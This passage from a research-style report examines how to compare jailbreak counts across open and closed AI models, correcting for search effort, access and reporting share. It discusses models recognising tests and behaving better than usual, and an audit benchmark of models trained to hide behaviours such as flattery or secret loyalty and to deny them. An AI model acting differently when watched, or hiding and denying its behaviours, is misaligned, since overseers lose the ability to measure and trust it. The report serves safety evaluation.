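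Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If Astra failed in 2% of all samples, and only when it didn't suspect a test, its failure rate in the other samples would be 3.4%, which would probably be a better guide to its behaviour in real use. Another model could also fail in 2% of samples without ever suspecting a test, so two models with the same score could fail at different rates in real use.

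The effect of models suspecting a test can also be small. OpenAI gave its models tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and looked for misbehaviour. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, had 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was 37% when OpenAI left out every task in which any of the models had mentioned a possible test. This suggests that suspicion had little effect on the comparison, but the check excluded only tasks where the models wrote down their suspicions in their reasoning. Suspicion probably distorts tests of ordinary misbehaviour more than jailbreak tests, because a request for help with a weapon is suspicious whether or not it comes from a tester.

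### Success rate or cost to break

For random attacks, the average cost of a first success is the cost of one attack divided by the success rate. FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5 (63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks, at about $58 per jailbreak) imply that each attack cost about $3.70. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5, so the difference in cost per jailbreak between the two models reflects the price of using them as well as the strength of their safeguards.

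The two measures differ more when people design the attacks. The UK institute's testers took ten minutes to find a jailbreak for one model and seven hours for another, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. Success rates measured with them would have been about the same, and only the search time showed that the second model was much harder to break. Success rates near 100% have the same weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time, which does not distinguish it from a model that took several hours longer to break.

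Cost to break has a serious limitation: it reflects only the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, anyone can copy it in seconds until the developer blocks it. The measure is therefore most useful for judging how well a model would withstand a determined attacker who has to find a new technique. A company worried about customers who paste in jailbreaks from the internet would learn more from how often current public jailbreaks succeed on the system it plans to use.

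## How evaluators can correct counts before comparing models

Fixed tests take time, money and access to every model. An evaluator without these may have only a record of jailbreaks reported under unequal conditions. The formulas from earlier sections can partly correct such a record if the evaluator can supply the numbers missing from it.

Each step in the table has some precedent, but nobody seems to have tried the whole sequence on AI models.

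| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose what "unsafe" means | Published work on measurement |
| 2. Fix the counting unit and the severity floor | Established practice for software, early drafts for jailbreaks |
| 3. Estimate search effort | Published methods, mostly using weak substitutes for hours |
| 4. Decide whether to adjust for access | A proposal based on Anderson's argument |
| 5. Estimate the reporting share | Published methods for disease counts, a proposal for jailbreaks |
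| 6. Fit a discovery curve | Published methods for software, a proposal for jailbreaks |
| 7. Report a range and check whether the ranking changes | Published methods from other fields |

Suppose people have reported 40 jailbreaks for a closed model after 10,000 hours of searching, and 25 for an open-weight model after 1,000 hours. Assume that an hour of searching with the weights achieves as much as four hours without them (λ = 4), and that testing before release was equivalent to 10 hours of searching without the weights for both models (t₀ = 10).

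### What to compare and what to count

*Increased security through open source* (2008) distinguishes security, exposure and risk, which people often confuse. Security is the number and severity of a system's vulnerabilities, exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, and risk also accounts for the damage. By these definitions, publishing source code leaves security unchanged, because it adds no bugs, but probably raises exposure at first. The example starts with the number of flaws, which K measures on the logarithmic discovery curve, and then returns to exposure.

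Evaluators can apply an exact definition of "unsafe" perfectly and still learn nothing about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

The counting unit matters because one flaw can produce many reports. In the final of a software security contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one team's system submitted more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single vulnerability (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). For jailbreaks, the best available unit is the family of techniques.

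The severity floor has to be the same for every model, even though developers' rules differ. Anthropic planned to block some hacking requests on Fable 5 that security professionals make every day, such as help with authorised break-in tests. Getting Fable 5 to help with one would count as a jailbreak. A model that allows these requests would have fewer reported jailbreaks because its rules are looser. Evaluators can avoid penalising stricter rules by counting only results that would substantially help an attacker, and by including help that a model gives without a jailbreak.

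### Hours, access and the reporting share

To compare the number of flaws, the evaluator must express both searches in the same unit. The open model's 1,000 hours with the weights are equivalent to 4,000 hours without them. Before any correction for reporting, K is 40/ln(1,001), or 5.8, for the closed model and 25/ln(401), or 4.2, for the open one.

Dividing by the reporting share completes the correction:

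| Reporting share, closed | Reporting share, open | K, closed | K, open | Model with more flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 5.2 | Closed |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | Open |

The ranking depends on these two shares, which nobody publishes, and both pairs of values are believable. A closed model's share might be 0.5 if half the finders have signed confidentiality agreements, or 0.9 if most of them want fame. An open model's share might be 0.8 if academics do most of the searching, or 0.4 if most finders are hobbyists and criminals who keep quiet.

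Using a different curve doesn't settle which model has more flaws. If every flaw were equally easy to find, with a find rate of 0.001 per hour without the weights, the first pair of shares would give 80 flaws in the closed model and 32 in the open one. The second pair would give 44 and 64.

The evaluator can avoid guessing the reporting shares by working out the ratio between them at which the ranking changes. The closed model has the higher K unless its share is more than about 1.4 times the open model's (5.79/4.17 = 1.39). Chance variation in counts as small as 40 and 25 widens this threshold to a band from roughly 0.8 to 2.3. The closed model has more flaws if the ratio is below the band, and the open model has more if it is above. Inside the band, the evaluator can't tell which has more. The second pair of shares has a ratio of 2.25, so the ranking it gives could be due to chance.

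Errors in the hours affect K much less than errors in the reporting share, because K depends on the logarithm of the hours. If the true effort on the closed model was 3,000 hours instead of 10,000, its K rises by 21%, and if it was 30,000, its K falls by 14%. Halving the assumed reporting share doubles K. An evaluator with limited time should therefore spend it on estimating the reporting share.

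If "unsafe" means exposure, the answer depends less on which pair of shares is right. Nobody can repair the downloaded copies of the open model, so an attacker who has the weights starts from the flaws present at release and finds them at a rate of K × λ/t₀ per hour. Finding one takes about half an hour on average with the first pair and a quarter of an hour with the second. Suppose the closed model's developer has repaired only the publicly reported flaws, and the unreported ones are just as easy to find. An attacker would then need about 1.7 hours with the first pair and 15 hours with the second, so the evaluator can rank the open model as more exposed with either pair.

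### Substitutes for search hours

Search effort is easiest to measure when a program does the searching. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021) related the number of security issues a scanner found in each software package to the number of files and lines it scanned. For jailbreaks, most of the effort is not recorded, so evaluators have to use a proxy.

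| Substitute | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Downloads of open weights | One download may lead to no testing or to thousands of hours of it |
| Number of users | Most users never look for flaws |
| Bounty spending | Developers pay for successes, so fruitless searching costs them little |
| Research papers | One paper may test a dozen models briefly, and failed attacks often go unpublished |

*A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins* (Ruohonen, 2018) shows how badly dividing counts by popularity can work. The study covered 1,657 plugins, which are add-ons for the website software WordPress, with 2,629 known vulnerabilities. Other things being equal, plugins with more than 100,000 installations had only about 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities as those with fewer than 100, despite having more than 1,000 times as many installations.

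More popular plugins had more reports, as one would expect if people prefer to search popular software. But plugins with a thousand times as many installations had only 2.3 times as many reports, so dividing reports by installations would make the popular plugins look hundreds of times safer. The study included only plugins with at least one known vulnerability, which probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is, but hardly by enough to justify simple division.

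Evaluators who adjust for bounty spending must also decide which model the money tested. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty attacked an unreleased safety system running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That testing is weak evidence about the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that customers were using, and only part of it counts towards later models with a revised system.

An evaluator who must use substitutes for testing hours can try several and check whether the ranking stays the same. The evaluator can also calibrate them on models whose testers have published their hours. If ten times as many papers usually go with three times as many hours, the evaluator can use that relationship instead of assuming that hours rise in proportion to papers. Because K changes slowly with hours, a substitute that is accurate to within a factor of three may be good enough.

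### Regression with an effort offset

With records for many models, an evaluator can estimate the effects of several factors at once. The usual tool is a count regression:

ln(expected count) = ln(effort) + a + b × open

Here "open" is 1 for open-weight models and 0 for closed ones, and the regression estimates a and b. The term ln(effort) is an offset, so its coefficient is fixed at 1 and doubling the effort doubles the expected count. At equal effort, open models have e^b times as many reports as closed ones. The simplest version, Poisson regression, assumes that counts vary only as much as random, independent events would. Negative binomial regression allows more variation, which suits jailbreak counts because one tester can add a dozen reports in a week.

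This offset divides reports by hours, which over-corrects, for the reasons given earlier. If reports follow the logarithmic curve, the right offset is ln(ln(1 + t/t₀)). Leaving λ aside, the ordinary offset makes the open model in the example look 6.25 times as bad as the closed one, while the offset based on the curve makes it look slightly better.

Comparing counts without accounting for the effort spent finding flaws can make good security practice look harmful. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared vulnerability counts for packages in two software collections with automated scores for good security practice. Packages with better scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Good practice is unlikely to create flaws, so a more plausible explanation is that well-run projects attract more scrutiny and make reporting easier.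 One of the four practices that best predicted the count was having a published security policy, which often includes instructions for reporting flaws.

Even a regression with perfect effort data can't separate the effect of openness from how many flaws the models have if each model has only one kind of access. Suppose open models have twice as many reports as closed ones at equal effort. They might have twice as many flaws, with openness making no difference. They might also have the same number of flaws, with openness doubling the reports, or half as many, with openness quadrupling them. Adding more models would give a more precise estimate of the factor of two, but all three explanations would still fit equally well.

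The reporting share causes a similar problem. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) studied recorded tuberculosis cases in 557 regions of Brazil. The expected number of recorded cases is the true number multiplied by the chance that the health system records each one, so a high true number with poor recording can produce the same data as a low true number with good recording. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that, without further assumptions, a reporting share of 100% always fits the data.

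Stoner and colleagues addressed this problem by specifying plausible reporting rates in their statistical model beforehand. For tuberculosis in Brazil, they could draw on a World Health Organization estimate that the country detected between 84% and 91% of cases in the years studied. No comparable estimate exists for jailbreaks. Another solution is to include data from some places where recording is known to be complete.

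Analysts cannot tell from the data whether a factor affects the true number of jailbreaks and failures or how many get reported. They have to decide that in advance, and openness may well affect both.

### Crossed tests

Separating openness from quality requires testing the same model with more than one kind of access. An evaluator can put an open model behind an interface that accepts only prompts, and a closed developer can give auditors deeper access than customers have. Here is an invented example in which comparable teams spend 500 hours on each combination:

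| | Prompts only | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in the open model | 18 | 24 |
| Flaws found in the closed model | 12 | 16 |

Outsiders have the open model's weights but can only send prompts to the closed one, so the public record would resemble the 24 finds for the open model and the 12 for the closed one. The open model would look twice as flawed. In the full table, it has 1.5 times as many finds as the closed model under either kind of access, and deeper access raises the finds for both models by a third. These figures fit the logarithmic curve with λ = 4, t₀ = 10, and K values of 4.5 for the open model and 3 for the closed one.

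Government testers have already worked under conditions close to those in the closed model's row. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving them versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers also received details of how the safeguards worked and saw how the safety classifiers scored their attempts. Anthropic says this access led to more sophisticated discoveries, including universal jailbreaks.

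It published neither the hours nor the number of finds for each version, so outsiders cannot calculate λ from the exercise. Even with those figures, the calculation would have been difficult, because testers developed attacks on the unprotected models and then refined them against stronger defences, so their later work benefited from what they had already learned. To measure λ, organisers would have to use separate teams for each kind of access or randomise the order of testing.

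Having the same testers attack several models, as Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute already does, is easier and removes differences in tester skill. The comparison would be stronger if testers took the models in random order, since someone who has just broken one model may break the next one faster.

The easiest check of this kind is to rerun each reported jailbreak on other models before adding it to one model's count. When Anthropic did this with the exploit code from Amazon's report on Fable 5, every other model it tried produced the same result. A count that lists such a finding only under Fable 5 reflects which model the researchers chose to test.

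### Planting known flaws

Testers can't tell what share of a model's flaws they have missed, but organisers can estimate it by planting some flaws themselves. If testers find 12 of 20 planted flaws (60%) and 30 unplanted ones, that implies about 50 unplanted flaws in total (30/0.6). With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% interval for that total is roughly 37 to 83 from chance alone. Leverett and colleagues list this method among the published approaches to forecasting vulnerabilities.

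For DARPA's August 2025 contest, the organisers put 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written by hand, into real open-source software. Seven teams' automated systems searched for them over about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of access to AI models. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the winning system found 43, or 68%. When Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard fuzzer under laboratory conditions, it found 34.

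The teams had equal budgets, but their searches were not equal because several systems crashed or stalled, two of them probably because a single project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a low score may reflect an outage instead of a lack of ability. That distinction matters less for correcting a count than for judging the teams, because the evaluator needs to know how much a search found, whatever the reason.

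However, planted flaws may be much easier to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers on programs with artificial bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In the main set of programs, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 artificial bugs (85%) but none of the 50 known natural vulnerabilities. The artificial bugs tended to be in parts of the code that the fuzzers reached easily.

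An evaluator who relied on the 85% would have concluded that few flaws were left. DARPA's organisers reduced this problem by modelling their planted flaws on real past ones, but the share of planted flaws found is still best treated as an upper limit on the share of real flaws found.

Researchers have also planted flaws in AI models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With an extra tool, the share ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%, depending on the tool.

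The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internal workings did worse, and one of them did worse than chat alone. Access to the weights may therefore add little unless the tester can use it well, so λ depends on the tester as well as the model. But hidden behaviours differ from jailbreaks, and a stronger investigator might have learned more from the internal tools.

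How the researchers planted a behaviour also mattered. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but it gave much smaller gains on models that had learned it from examples.

For jailbreaks, a developer could give testers a copy of its service with deliberate gaps in the filters and harmless topics standing in for dangerous ones. This proposal is also untested. It would measure how many flaws testers find, but not how many the public would report, because invited testers already have someone to report to.

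### What developers and databases would have to publish

Most of the missing numbers already exist in somebody's files, and publishing them wouldn't reveal how any jailbreak works.

| Figure | Who could publish it | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and attempts on each version, by testers' skill and access | Developers, outside testers, bounty platforms | Search effort and λ |
| Hours of testing before release | Developers | t₀ |
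| Distinct flaws known, and how many are public | Developers | The reporting share |
| Number of people who found each flaw independently | Developers, bounty platforms | Flaws not yet found |
| Dates of repairs and safeguard changes | Developers | Which reports concern the same version |
| Rules for counting and grading entries | Databases | The counting unit and severity floor |
| Discovery date, model version and access for each entry | Databases | The discovery curve |
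| Results of rerunning each entry on other models | Databases | Flaws listed under too few models |

The information in the third row would help most to settle the example. If the closed model's developer knew of 80 distinct flaws, including the 40 on the public record, the reporting share would be at most 0.5, and lower if other people had found more flaws and told nobody. K would then be at least 11.6. The open model's K could be higher only if its reporting share were below about 0.36.

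Figures for open-weight models will be harder to get, because their developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Outside testers would have to publish how many hours they spent testing, including hours when they found no flaws. Evaluators could also survey people who test open models about how many flaws they have found and how many they have published, although criminals wouldn't answer.

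The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would make counts more consistent. But unless it also published how many hours people spent searching for jailbreaks in each model, models that few people test would still look safer by comparison. They also want independent experts to hear appeals against developers' severity grades, with published figures on how often developers overrule the experts. That would show whether a low count of serious jailbreaks is partly due to lenient grading.

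### False precision and gaming

Comparing raw counts assumes that people tried equally hard to make both models fail and were equally likely to report the failures they found. These assumptions are harder to notice than the ones used to correct the counts, and usually less plausible. Critics could still object that a corrected figure such as 11.6 looks like a measurement when it is mostly assumption, and readers who would doubt "40 reports" may trust it because it comes from a formula.

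Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. In the example, suppose the factors are 1.5 for each reporting share, 2 for λ, 3 for the hours and 10 for t₀. If both reporting shares centre on 0.6, the probability that the closed model has more flaws is about 75%. If they centre on 0.65 for the closed model and 0.4 for the open one, it falls to about 37%. No data support either choice, so publishing one of these percentages alone would be misleading. The objection is right about single figures, whether values of K or probabilities. It is much weaker against a statement that the ranking changes when one reporting share is about 1.4 times the other, because readers can check that against their own beliefs.

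Publishing effort also gives developers a reason to inflate it. A company could run millions of weak automated attacks and report the hours as testing. If evaluators divided reports by hours, a tenfold exaggeration would make the model look ten times better. On the logarithmic curve, claiming 100,000 hours instead of 10,000 lowers the closed model's K by only 25%. Claiming a reporting share of 0.9 when the true share is 0.5 lowers K by 44%, so outside auditors should check the reporting share first. Planting flaws would reveal weak testing, since testers who find few of them haven't searched well, however many hours they log.

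These risks are a better reason to verify the figures than to keep them secret. Developers already choose which test results to advertise, and they can exaggerate a claim of "thousands of hours" of testing more easily than a log that an auditor can inspect.

### When to abstain

An evaluator should not rank two models when plausible values for the missing numbers would reverse the order. There is a precedent in *AgOSS* (2026), a study of open-source agricultural software that compared 47 projects with 83 similar ones and repeated the random matching 1,000 times. The difference in vulnerability counts had the same direction in only 71% of the repeats. Eight projects had no suitable match, and the direction also changed depending on whether the researchers assigned those projects the best or the worst results seen elsewhere.

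By this rule, the evaluator in the example should abstain from judging which model has more flaws, but can still say that the open model is easier to break. Abstaining also makes sense when a plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the limit Mengesha and colleagues use, or when a closed model has changed so much that its reports concern different systems. A model with no reports and no record of testing can't be ranked, because the lack of evidence is consistent with any number of flaws.

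Evaluators who decline to compare two models are more useful if they name the figure that would settle the question. In this case, it is the number of distinct flaws the closed model's developer knows about, which the developer could publish in one sentence.
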